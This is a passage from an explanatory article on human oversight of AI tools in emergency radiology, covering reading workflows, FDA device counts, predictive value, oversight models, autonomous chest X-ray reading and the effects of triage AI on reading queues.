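# Human oversight of AI in emergency radiology

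## Emergency imaging and the AI tools used in it

Emergency radiology is the imaging of acutely ill or injured patients. Radiologists read these scans at all hours and under time pressure, while the treating doctor waits for the result to decide on surgery, a drug or discharge. Aydin, Ece and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency radiology*, write that scans keep increasing in number and complexity without a matching rise in the number of radiologists.

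Hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this load. The software reorders the queue of unread scans, marks suspected findings, takes measurements and drafts reports. A clinician is still responsible for the diagnosis, so hospitals need some form of human oversight, meaning ways for a person to notice, correct or stop an AI tool's errors before or after they affect care. What oversight can achieve depends largely on where the software is used in the pathway and who handles the scan next.

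### From the order to the treating doctor

Suppose a woman of 78 who takes a blood thinner falls at home and arrives at an emergency department, drowsy, at half past two in the morning. The emergency doctor suspects bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage) and orders a CT scan of her head, a set of cross-sectional X-ray images. Aydin and colleagues ask emergency doctors to state the clinical context, the specific worry and the relevant history in the order, because radiologists use these to decide which scan to read first and what to look for. An order that mentions the fall but not the blood thinner gives everyone who handles the scan afterwards less information. Software that takes only the images as input receives none of this information, whatever the order says.

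A protocol then sets how the scanner runs. For a suspected stroke, a department may combine a plain CT with CT angiography, which shows the blood vessels, and CT perfusion, which shows blood flow through the brain. The radiographer (in the United States, the technologist) positions the patient, runs the scan and checks the images. If the patient moved her head, the radiographer is the first person who can spot the blur and repeat the scan.

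The quality of that check also affects any AI tool that later receives the images. The American College of Radiology, the main professional body of US radiologists, recommends in its *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that technologists in an AI workflow learn what the tool is for, what kind of images it requires, and how to assess and correct poor ones. Poor images are common in emergency departments, and Ashiq, Munir and Yousaf (2026) point out in *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine* that an algorithm trained on high-quality images may perform differently on incomplete or motion-blurred scans taken during resuscitation.

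The finished images go to the hospital's digital archive, and the scan joins the radiologists' reading queue, or worklist. AI tools that analyse images typically run at about this point, before anyone has opened the scan. Whoever manages the queue or picks scans from it can still move the woman's scan ahead of others, and an emergency doctor can phone to ask for this.

In a teaching hospital at night, a trainee often reads the images first and issues a preliminary reading, which the emergency doctor may use to start treatment. A senior radiologist later reviews the same images, corrects the reading where necessary and signs the final report. This review can catch mistakes, but if it happens in the morning, staff may have already acted on them. Aydin and colleagues cite reports that non-academic centres make more use of teleradiology, in which a radiologist reads the scan from another site,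 because they lack trainees and struggle to find radiologists willing to work nights in rural areas.

The result then has to reach the treating doctor. For life-threatening findings, Aydin and colleagues recommend a closed-loop alert, a message that stays open until the recipient confirms it. Radiologists also usually reserve phone calls for such findings, because a call takes time and interrupts other work. The treating doctor is the last person in the chain and the only one who can see the patient. If the report describes a normal brain but the woman is becoming harder to wake, the doctor can ask for a second look or a second scan.

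Night work weakens several of these checks. Aydin and colleagues associate night shifts with fatigue and lower diagnostic accuracy, and busy periods and off-hours with a greater risk of error. They propose shifts that rotate forwards from day to evening to night, limits on consecutive nights, and short naps around the body's low point between two and four in the morning, which is when the woman in the example arrives. The naps last 10 to 20 minutes because longer ones risk leaving the radiologist groggy.

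Interruptions are harder to prevent through design. Aydin and colleagues suggest a quiet reading station close to the emergency department, where the radiologist can watch scans as they happen and talk to the doctors who ordered them, but being nearby presumably also makes the radiologist easier to interrupt. Ashiq and colleagues describe emergency work as fast and prone to interruption, and warn that a tool that adds clicks or badly timed alerts may increase the workload it was meant to reduce.

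The harm from a delay is less clear than the urgency of the setting suggests. Aydin and colleagues repeat a figure that each additional three minutes in the emergency department raises the likelihood of death by about 1%. The figure comes from a 2011 study of patients for whom hospitals had called out the trauma team, and it describes an association with total length of stay. It does not show that reading a scan three minutes sooner would lower the likelihood of death, and it may not apply to patients with less severe injuries.

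### What goes in and what comes out

The American College of Radiology classifies several kinds of imaging software by task, using abbreviations that begin with CAD, for "computer-aided". Report drafting belongs to a newer category, generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images.

| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes out | Emergency example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage AI (CADt) | A new scan | A flag for a suspected urgent finding, which moves the scan up the queue | Possible haemorrhage on a head CT |
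| Detection AI (CADe) | A new scan | Marks on the image at suspected findings | An outlined fracture on a wrist X-ray |
| Diagnosis AI (CADx) | A scan or a region of it | An assessment of which disease is present or how likely it is | The likelihood that a shadow on a chest X-ray is pneumonia |
| Measurement AI | A scan | A number | A score for the extent of early stroke damage on CT |
| Report-drafting AI | Images, notes or earlier reports | Text for a radiologist to edit | A draft report on a head CT |

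A single product may do several of these things, but their outputs need to be checked in different ways. If triage AI wrongly flags the woman's scan, a radiologist opens it early and finds nothing, and whoever was next in line waits longer. An error in a drafted report appears as a finished sentence, and the radiologist has to catch it while editing.

Aydin and colleagues note that most current models are designed for specific conditions and perform worse in rare or complex cases. A haemorrhage tool that runs on the woman's head CT may therefore not flag a fracture at the edge of the same images. Without a status display, a reader also cannot tell whether a missing flag means that the tool found nothing or that it rejected the scan for poor image quality or an unsupported file format. The American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to display whether a scan is still being processed,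 has been analysed or was rejected, and why.

Hospitals also choose who receives the AI's output. The College asks practices to consider whether results go straight into the patient's record or only after review by a qualified user. It defines a qualified user as someone licensed and trained to interpret the images without the AI. It also asks whether other members of the care team can open the results directly. If they can, the emergency doctor may see a flag before any radiologist has seen the scan.

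### How many tools there are

The most complete public count of AI-enabled medical devices comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, including software, for sale in the United States. The FDA updated its list of these devices on 4 September 2026, according to its *CDRH New* page. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 devices on the list, of which 1,230, or about 76%, are in radiology. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) reports 331 authorisations in 2025, compared with an average of two a year between 1995 and 2015. Radiology's share of authorisations fell from 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025.

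These totals are a poor guide to what an emergency department might use. "Radiology" here means the FDA review panel that handled the device, and that panel also covers mammography, dental imaging and the planning of radiation therapy. Some of the devices are machines rather than software that reads images. *AI in imaging*, an older analysis, classed 124 of 350 radiology devices authorised in the three years to July 2023 as hardware. Lee and Youn also count each authorisation separately, so an updated version of an existing product can appear as a new entry. The FDA cautioned in 2023 that the list was not exhaustive.

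The best available figure for emergency care comes from Morey, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), who found in *FDA-reviewed artificial intelligence-enabled products applicable to emergency medicine* that 154 of 610 unique products, or 25%, had applications in emergency medicine. They began with the 882 products on the FDA's list as of March 2024 and removed 272 that were updates of earlier products. Aydin and colleagues misreport the 25% as 154 of 882, which is only about 17%. The radiology panel had handled 121 of the 154 products.

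Emergency physicians selected the 154 products by judging whether doctors could use each one in acute care, so these are candidates for use. They also rated each product's likely net health benefit, and gave 30 a rating of "comparable or incremental" with moderate certainty. The list has grown a great deal since. If emergency products still made up the same share of entries, there would now be around 280 of them, but the mix of new products may well have changed.

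None of these figures measures use. An entry on the FDA list identifies a device and its maker, but does not show whether any hospital uses it. As Lee and Youn write, "authorization is not adoption". *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for practising radiologists, describes widespread clinical adoption as still limited but gives no number. The count of cleared tools is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the FDA-authorised choices open to a US hospital.

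Authorisation also gives limited assurance of benefit. Mesko counts 1,553 of the 1,614 devices as cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for AI devices across all medical specialties and could link only 34 of the 1,357 to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Such a search can miss unregistered or unpublished studies, but it would have to miss a great many for such trials and evaluations to be common. For radiology alone, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, reviewed premarket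 submissions and concluded that gaps in testing reinforce the need for clinical oversight.

This count excludes most report-drafting tools. The American College of Radiology treats generative AI as a class not currently subject to FDA device regulation and recommends additional local oversight for it. Mesko states that no device on the FDA's list uses generative AI. This is hard to confirm from the list because the FDA has not yet tagged products that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative tools. It has only signalled that it will, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

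### How far to trust a flag

With thin evidence on patient outcomes, hospitals lean on measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom a tool correctly flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears. A radiologist looking at a flag needs a different number, the probability that this particular patient has the disease. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It depends on sensitivity and specificity and also on prevalence, the share of all scanned patients who have the disease:

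positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a haemorrhage tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity runs on 1,000 head CTs at each of two hospitals. Haemorrhages appear in 10% of the scans at one hospital and 2% at the other.

| Per 1,000 scans | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a haemorrhage | 100 | 20 |
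| True flags | 90 | 18 |
| Misses | 10 | 2 |
| Patients without a haemorrhage | 900 | 980 |
| False flags | 45 | 49 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 27% |

Both columns describe the same software. Two in three flags are right in the first hospital, but only just over one in four are right in the second, because it has fewer haemorrhages to find and slightly more healthy patients to flag by mistake. A department that scans almost everyone who falls will probably get results closer to the second column than one that scans only patients with obvious head injuries. This is why the American College of Radiology expects users to understand how prevalence affects a tool's performance.

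An unflagged scan is more reassuring at the hospital with lower prevalence, even though that hospital's flags are less often correct. At 10% prevalence, 10 of the 865 unflagged patients have a haemorrhage, or about 1 in 87. At 2%, it is 2 of 933, or about 1 in 470. A missed bleed is just as dangerous to the patient at either hospital.

The example holds sensitivity and specificity constant, but both can vary in real hospitals. Ashiq and colleagues list scanner differences, patient positioning, image artefacts and the mix of adults and children among the factors that can affect performance. They also warn against taking a displayed probability at face value. A tool may be unreliable on an ambiguous image, or on one unlike anything in its training data, even when it assigns a high probability. They recommend calibrated confidence where feasible. In a well-calibrated tool, about 80 of every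 100 patients assigned an 80% probability of disease have the disease.

Even with good figures on a tool's performance, a reader can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is accepting automated output, including wrong output, without enough scrutiny. Automation neglect is giving AI output less weight than its accuracy warrants. With the woman who fell, a tired trainee might overlook a thin bleed because the software had not flagged the scan, or might dismiss a correct flag because the last three that night were false.

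## Models of human oversight and what a human check adds

A trainee who misses a bleed the software did not flag, or dismisses a correct flag, is still formally overseeing the software. How much this check protects the patient depends on when the trainee sees the output and how often they catch the software's mistakes without adding their own.

### Five positions for the person

The word "loop" may come from control theory, according to *Let Me Take Over*, a paper on human control of autonomous systems. In control theory, a loop is the cycle in which a system measures and adjusts its own state. In imaging, it is roughly the path from a scan, through the software's output, to something happening to the patient. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) places human oversight on a spectrum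 of five models: in the loop, in a parallel loop, on the loop, over the loop and out of the loop. Each model strikes a different balance between the work of checking and the risk of letting software act alone. Other writers use only three or four categories, so the meanings of "parallel" and "over" are less settled than the rest.

*Clinical AI in Radiology* defines "human in the loop" as qualified staff reviewing each output, and correcting it where necessary, before it influences care. For the woman who fell, the radiologist opens the head CT, sees the tool's outline around a suspected bleed and decides whether to mention it in the report. The radiologist can intervene at any time before signing. An error gets through only if the radiologist fails to notice it, and a bleed that the tool did not mark is the easiest to overlook.

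The term "parallel loop" most naturally suggests two separate readings of the same scan. The radiologist reports the woman's CT without seeing the AI result, so the software cannot sway that reading. The software analyses the scan independently, and a mismatch prompts a second look. Errors go unnoticed when both readings contain the same mistake. They can also do harm if the comparison comes too late, for instance if the hospital compares overnight reports only in the morning, after the woman has gone home.

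In on-the-loop oversight, the software acts first and a person monitors it. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, describe an AI tool that acts without prior review while staff oversee it asynchronously, for example by checking selected actions shortly afterwards. Triage AI works this way when it moves a scan up the queue before anyone looks at it. Hughes (2026), in *In the Loop, On the Loop, Off the Loop*, an article for the health-technology events company HLTH, describes a radiologist who steps in when the AI's performance drifts but does not audit every case.

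Venugopal and colleagues favour this model for high-stakes imaging, and one of their examples shows its strength and its limitation. A scanner received a software update in week 6, and in week 7 the triage tool's outputs for that scanner had moved far enough from their usual pattern to set off an alert. Staff investigated, paused the tool, fixed an error in how it prepared images, and had it running normally again by week 10. The supervisor saw a chart covering many patients. The pause protected later patients, but any scan that the tool had wrongly prioritised before then had already been delayed or moved ahead of others.

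A human over the loop presumably governs the use of the tool and leaves its outputs to others. This resembles "human-in-command", which *Let Me Take Over* lists among the oversight mechanisms proposed by a European Union expert group. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a radiology governance committee that limits an AI tool to certain patient groups. Such a committee might exclude patients with recent brain surgery because, according to the same paper, head CT tools underperform on postoperative changes. Its members see audits and incident reports, and they act over weeks or months. They cannot catch an individual wrong result, and they may miss a pattern hidden by averaging in the summary figures.

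In an out-of-the-loop model, no radiologist looks at the scan before the result takes effect. For example, software reports a chest X-ray as normal, and the emergency doctor sends the patient home. Staff see only the cases the software escalates, so if it wrongly clears an abnormal X-ray, the error goes unnoticed unless the treating doctor doubts the result, the patient comes back or an audit finds it.

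These labels apply to individual actions, so one product can carry several of them. With triage AI, a human is on the loop for the order of the queue but in the loop for the diagnosis, because a radiologist eventually reads every scan. If the emergency doctor sees the AI's flag first and treats the patient based on it, the radiologist is no longer in the loop for that treatment decision. A hospital's statement that it keeps a human in the loop therefore means little unless it specifies which decision it covers.

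### What a lone radiologist can check at night

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity carried out by named people who have the training and time for it, and judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. They distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the software fails or reaches its limits. The next is error detection, in which a person recognises a wrong output and decides whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, also known as complementarity, in which person and software together outperform either alone.

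The framework sets three conditions for monitoring, which are that the right information is available, that the overseer detects it, and that the overseer interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must also be capable of acting, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. A radiologist reading alone overnight meets these conditions much more easily for one kind of error than for the other.

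| Condition | The tool flags a healthy patient | The tool misses a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | The mark and the images are on the same screen | Only the images show the bleed, and the missing flag looks like any correct negative result |
| Information detected | The mark points to the place to check | The radiologist has to search the whole scan unprompted |
| Information interpreted | The question is narrow: blood, or something that resembles it, such as a calcification | The radiologist has to trust a faint finding that the tool did not mark |
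| Capability to act | The radiologist has the authority and skill to reject the mark | Authority and skill are the same, but a long search suffers more from fatigue |
| Feasibility | Rejecting the mark takes seconds | A full search takes minutes on every scan, and most scans contain no bleed |

At night, radiologists can manage handover if the display shows that the tool rejected a blurred scan, and they can also correct false flags. To find the tool's misses, however, they must read each scan as carefully as if the tool did not exist, which is hard to reconcile with using it to save time. Gaube and colleagues list time pressure, interruptions and high workload as constraints on this task.

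A radiologist reading alone at night also has little help from the rest of the hospital. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single cases from systemic oversight, in which senior radiologists and safety staff look for patterns across many cases, and from compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. If the tool starts failing at one in the morning, the radiologist may notice several odd flags but probably has no dashboard to check them against, and the people who can suspend the tool are likely to be asleep. Getting a second opinion means waking a colleague. A hospital could fix part of this cheaply by giving the night radiologist permission to hide the tool's output and a phone number to call.

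*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes a monitoring system that uses an ensemble of models to assess a haemorrhage tool's output case by case. The system needs neither the correct diagnosis nor access to the tool's inner workings. A policy brief on the method, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), presents it as a way to signal low confidence in real time. A warning on a scan the tool had not flagged would give the night radiologist a reason to search that scan more carefully. The system will not help with a bleed so faint that the monitoring models also miss it.

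The framework is conceptual. Gaube and colleagues used it to describe oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and head CT reading, which suggests that people can use it to find gaps in their own oversight arrangements. This does not show that hospitals meeting all five conditions make fewer errors. The framework's most useful point may be that poorly designed oversight makes a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

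### What the check adds, in numbers

The difference between false flags and misses matters because the two affect the final diagnosis through separate routes. Consider first only the patients who have a haemorrhage. The tool flags a share Se of them, its sensitivity, and misses the remaining 1 − Se. Let *a* be the chance that the radiologist accepts a correct flag, and *r* the chance that the radiologist finds a bleed the tool missed. A patient can reach the right diagnosis by either route, so the shares add up:

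team sensitivity = Se × a + (1 − Se) × r

A radiologist's check can make sensitivity higher or lower than that of the AI tool alone. If a tool has a sensitivity of 0.90, it flags 900 of 1,000 patients with a haemorrhage. A radiologist who accepts 98% of these correct flags wrongly rejects 18, which leaves 882. If the radiologist also finds half of the 100 haemorrhages the tool missed, the total rises to 932, a team sensitivity of 0.932. If the radiologist finds only one in ten, the total is 892, and the team's sensitivity of 0.892 is lower than the tool's 0.90.

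The check raises sensitivity only if the radiologist rescues more patients than he or she loses, that is, if (1 − Se) × r is greater than Se × (1 − a). Rearranged, this gives the smallest useful value of *r*:

r > Se × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − Se)

| Tool's sensitivity | Share of missed bleeds the radiologist must exceed (a = 0.98) |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 38% |
| 0.98 | 98% |
| 0.99 | Not achievable |

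A more sensitive tool is harder for a human check to improve on, because it leaves fewer missed bleeds for the radiologist to catch and produces more correct flags that the radiologist might reject by mistake. The remaining misses are probably also the hardest cases, so *r* is likely to be lower than the radiologist's sensitivity across all haemorrhages. A radiologist who finds 90% of all bleeds may find a much smaller share of those the tool missed.

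A matching formula covers the healthy patients. Sp is the tool's specificity, *c* the chance that the radiologist agrees when the tool correctly clears someone, and *d* the chance that the radiologist dismisses a false flag:

team specificity = Sp × c + (1 − Sp) × d

With Sp at 0.95, *c* at 0.99 and *d* at 0.80, team specificity is 0.9405 + 0.04, or about 0.98. In the earlier example, where 10% of head CTs show a haemorrhage, the check would cut false positives from 45 to about 18 per 1,000 scans. With *r* at only 0.1, it would also lower the number of haemorrhages found from 90 to 89.2. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. A false positive could lead a hospital to stop a blood thinner that the patient needs, but a missed bleed can kill. Many hospitals would presumably accept the trade-off, so a check that slightly lowers sensitivity may still be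 worth having.

A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs to compare the team with the radiologist alone, which the same formula can do. Suppose that, without AI, the radiologist would find 93% of the bleeds that the tool can detect and 60% of those it would miss. The radiologist's own sensitivity is then 0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.60, or 0.897. Seeing the flags raises the 93% to 98%, which adds 4.5 percentage points to overall sensitivity. If the absence of a flag reassures the radiologist and the 60% falls to 50%, overall sensitivity loses only one point and the team reaches 0.932, better than either alone. If the 60% falls to 10%, the loss is five points and the team reaches only 0.892, worse than either alone.

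These inputs are illustrative, and real values of *a* and *r* are hard to obtain. Hospital records more readily yield rates of agreement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of AI for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs), tabulates for each shift how often radiologists diagnose an embolism when the AI predicted one and when it did not. Such a table can show whether radiologists behave differently at night. But it groups patients by the AI's output, and calculating *a* and *r* requires knowing who actually had the disease.

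Agreement rates can mislead a hospital because they vary with prevalence even when radiologists behave the same way. In the example above, the radiologist accepts 98% of correct flags and 20% of false ones. At 10% prevalence, two in three flags are correct and the radiologist agrees with 72% of all flags. At 2% prevalence, just over one in four is correct and the agreement rate falls to 41%. A manager comparing departments with these two prevalences might wrongly conclude that radiologists in the second distrust the software.

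High agreement between clinicians and AI is just as ambiguous. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that it may reflect appropriate reliance or overreliance, and that someone must adjudicate disagreements to tell human errors from AI errors. They cite a study from outside imaging in which generative AI extracted quality measures from hospital records, and nearly half of its discrepancies with human abstractors came from human error. A hospital that treats every signed radiology report as correct would count some of its radiologists' mistakes as successful overrides. Measuring how often clinicians defer to wrong output or reject correct output requires experiments.

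### Reading without a radiologist

The formula implies that an imperfect reader can only lower the sensitivity of a tool that is already sensitive enough. Proposals for autonomous reading, in which software issues the result itself, are based on this reasoning. The leading candidate is the normal chest X-ray, because departments take many of them and the software only has to recognise that nothing is wrong and pass everything else to a radiologist.

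At least one such product, Oxipit's ChestLink, is in use. Hughes says it clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist unless the AI flags uncertainty. Sectra, which sells hospitals systems for storing and viewing images, bought Oxipit in March 2026. Hughes reports that ChestLink has "99.9% sensitivity for normal chest X-rays" and clears 40 to 80% of cases at the sites that use it, but gives no source for these figures and does not say whether any of the sites is an emergency department. The sensitivity figure is also ambiguous. Taken literally, it is the share of normal X-rays that the tool recognises as normal, but patient safety depends on the share of abnormal X-rays that it wrongly clears.

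Prevalence matters as much for cleared X-rays as for flagged ones. Suppose a tool wrongly clears 1% of abnormal X-rays and correctly clears half of the normal ones. In one setting, 40% of X-rays are abnormal, as might happen in a busy emergency department. In the other, 10% are. The last two rows assume that a radiologist rechecks every cleared X-ray, finds half of the missed abnormalities and wrongly calls 1% of the normal ones abnormal.

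| Per 1,000 chest X-rays | 40% abnormal | 10% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays wrongly cleared | 4 | 1 |
| Normal X-rays correctly cleared | 300 | 450 |
| Abnormal share of cleared X-rays | 1 in 76 | 1 in 451 |
| Missed abnormalities a recheck would find | 2 | 0.5 |
| False findings a recheck would add | 3 | 4.5 |

The figures in the right-hand column are a reasonable argument for autonomy. A radiologist who rechecked 451 X-rays would find, on average, half of one missed abnormality and would raise several false alarms. The radiologist could spend that time on patients with strokes or major injuries. In the left-hand column, a cleared X-ray is about six times as likely to be abnormal, and a recheck finds one missed abnormality for every 152 X-rays. Both counts include trivial misses, such as an old healed fracture, on equal terms with serious ones, such as a collapsed lung.

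*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) is a joint statement from five radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. When it was published, few models were approved to work autonomously, and only in limited markets. The societies called for stringent performance standards, continuous testing and close study of how each system fails, because accuracy figures from vendors and regulatory approval might not hold in everyday practice. They also wanted robust continuous monitoring in place before any autonomous tool went into use.

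Monitoring is harder when an AI tool reads autonomously. Brady and colleagues note that hospitals can monitor many tools by comparing their output with the radiologist's report, and that users typically notice a tool's failures before the report is final. Autonomous reading removes both checks. Their statement suggests that hospitals could instead check a random sample of cases against the correct diagnosis, but detecting rare errors requires large samples. A hospital that rechecks 300 X-rays the tool has cleared and finds no mistakes can rule out, with 95% confidence, only an error rate above about 1%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, it would have to recheck about 3,000 and find no mistakes.

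Some designs keep part of the human check by letting the software decline a case. Poursoltan and colleagues mention models that can answer "I don't know" when their training data do not represent the patient well enough. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a similar design for prostate MRI, which is outside emergency imaging. Uncertain scans go to manual review, and users can send any other scan to a radiologist. This helps when the software is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong, but it does not flag errors made with high confidence. Poursoltan and colleagues do not see more automation as the natural goal, and they expect a human in the loop to remain the right long-term arrangement for many uses.

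Hospitals also have a financial reason to reduce human checks. Mitchell Katz, the physician who heads NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a panel on 25 March 2026, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", provided the regulatory challenge was met, according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*. Tech Newsday's *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology work* (2026) describes a plan in which AI would do the first reading and radiologists would step in only when something looked abnormal. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that Katz expected large savings and called AI "better than human beings" at spotting breast cancers.

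Radiologists objected quickly. Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's Department of Health Services, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful at a meeting on 12 April, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Others called it "dangerous" and "naive". Hu (2026), a radiology resident with ten years' experience as an AI research engineer, expects physicians to keep a pivotal role for the next 10 to 20 years. Katz's hospitals pay radiologists and the objectors are radiologists, so both sides have an interest in the answer, and their statements carry less weight than evidence would.

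Katz's evidence comes from mammography and transfers poorly to emergency imaging. In breast screening, radiologists look mainly for cancer, in people who are mostly healthy and can wait for an answer. An emergency chest X-ray may show pneumonia, a collapsed lung, a broken rib or a misplaced tube, and the treating doctor may act on it within minutes.

His plan would also lower the team's sensitivity. If radiologists never see the scans that the AI clears, *r* is zero and the formula for team sensitivity reduces to Se × a. With the haemorrhage figures used above, that gives 0.882, lower than the tool alone and well below the 0.932 of a team whose radiologist reads everything carefully. Specificity would rise to 0.99, because radiologists could remove false alarms but not add any. A hospital could compensate by setting the software to flag more scans, but radiologists would then have more to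 read, which would reduce the savings.

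## AI that reorders the reading queue

Triage AI changes the order in which radiologists read scans, but they still read every scan. If the software misses a bleed, the patient can wait longer than she would have without the software, because flagged scans move ahead of hers. Triage can still look like one of the safer uses of AI in emergency imaging, because a wrong flag wastes only a few minutes and a missing flag seems to leave the patient's place in the queue unchanged.

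### From the scanner to a new place in the queue

When the head CT of the woman who fell reaches the archive, the triage software receives a copy. It first checks whether it can process the scan, for example whether the scan shows the right part of the body and the patient is an adult. It then analyses the images and scores how strongly they suggest a haemorrhage.

A threshold determines which scans the AI flags. If the threshold is 0.5, a scan that scores 0.62 gets a flag and one that scores 0.48 does not. On a display that shows only flags, the scan that scored 0.48 looks the same as one that scored 0.02.

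A lower threshold catches more haemorrhages but also flags more patients who don't have one. Tools from different manufacturers balance the two differently. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study from 2025, compared three haemorrhage tools in routine use at several centres. The most sensitive tool had significantly lower specificity than the other two. The paper also cites earlier studies with specificities from 89.7% to 96%. In a department where 10% of head CTs show a haemorrhage, specificities in that range would produce 36 to 93 false flags per 1,000 scans.

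Some products automatically move a flagged scan up the worklist. Others notify the radiologist, who decides whether to leave the current scan and open the flagged one. BriefCase, a commercial haemorrhage tool, uses notifications, according to its entry in a registry kept by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). It runs alongside normal reading and accepts only scans of patients aged 18 or over. The preview it sends is compressed and not meant for diagnosis, so the radiologist still has to open the full images.

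The time from scan to report consists of transfer, software analysis, waiting, reading and signing. Triage AI can shorten only the waiting. If a radiologist would have opened the scan after three minutes and the software needs five, the flag arrives too late to help.

### Who waits longer

Reordering a queue does not give a radiologist more time to read scans. Suppose one radiologist has nine scans to read and spends ten minutes on each. The fourth scan belongs to a woman with a haemorrhage, and in the original order it would wait 30 minutes. The software misses her haemorrhage and flags the five scans behind hers, so those five move to the front. The radiologist now has eight scans to read before hers, and she waits 80 minutes.

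| Scans | Wait in the original order | Wait after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| First three, no flag | 0, 10 and 20 minutes | 50, 60 and 70 minutes |
| Fourth, missed haemorrhage | 30 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Last five, flagged | 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 minutes | 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes |
| Average of all nine | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

The five flagged scans are each read 40 minutes earlier and the other four are each read 50 minutes later, so the total time gained and the total time lost are both 200 minutes.

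This example is deliberately unfavourable, because the software flags more than half of the queue and every flagged scan starts at the back. If the flagged scans are instead scattered through the queue at random, the average effects are smaller. With *F* flagged scans, *U* unflagged scans and *t* minutes of reading per scan:

average gain for a flagged scan = U × t ÷ 2

average loss for an unflagged scan = F × t ÷ 2

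| Scans in the queue | Flagged | Average gain if flagged | Average loss if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 85 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 10 | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 3 | 1 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

The first row is the best argument for triage AI. With a sensitivity of 90%, nine in ten patients with a haemorrhage have their scans read an average of 85 minutes sooner, while the tenth waits 15 minutes longer. The average gain across all patients with a haemorrhage is 75 minutes, so a tool can miss some bleeds and still do a lot of good. The second row shows how a low threshold can waste this advantage. In the third row, the queue is so short that reordering it saves little time.

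These averages wrongly treat the missed patients as a random tenth. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* describes the problem in tools that detect large vessel occlusion, a blockage of a major brain artery that causes a severe stroke. One multicentre evaluation found a sensitivity of 69.2% for blockages in the second segment of the middle cerebral artery, compared with more than 87.3% in the first. Patients with second-segment blockages may still benefit from clot removal, but the tools are less likely to flag them, so they are more likely to wait behind others.

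Flags can also delay care for patients with emergencies that the tool isn't designed to detect. A haemorrhage tool that moves five head CTs to the front of a shared worklist will push back an abdominal CT showing a ruptured spleen. The tool's sensitivity for haemorrhage does not measure this harm.

On a busy night, an unflagged scan can lose its place several times to flagged scans that arrive later. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, cites a simulation of chest X-ray triage in which the average time to a report on a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes. The simulation also showed that the longest waits could increase without specific safeguards.

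One safeguard is to limit how long an unflagged scan can wait. Suppose the department with nine scans sets the limit at 60 minutes. The radiologist can then read three flagged scans first, but must start on the unflagged ones after 30 minutes to reach the woman's scan in time. She waits 60 minutes instead of 80. The last two flagged scans wait 70 and 80 minutes, as they would have without the software. If one of them shows a large bleed, that patient loses the benefit of a correct flag.

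With nine scans and one radiologist, someone waits 80 minutes whatever the reading order. A maximum wait therefore works best as a trigger for adding reading capacity, such as calling a second radiologist when a scan nears the limit. A department can also give an urgent request from the treating doctor at least as much weight as an AI flag, which could restore or improve the woman's place in the queue.

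### Measured effects on report times

Results for pulmonary embolism were already mixed before 2025. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a deployment in routine care in which reordering cut the mean report time for scans that showed an embolism from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. A Swiss study published in 2021 found no gain from an embolism tool in an emergency department. The mean in the first deployment covers all scans with an embolism, so it could have fallen even if patients whose embolism the tool missed waited longer.

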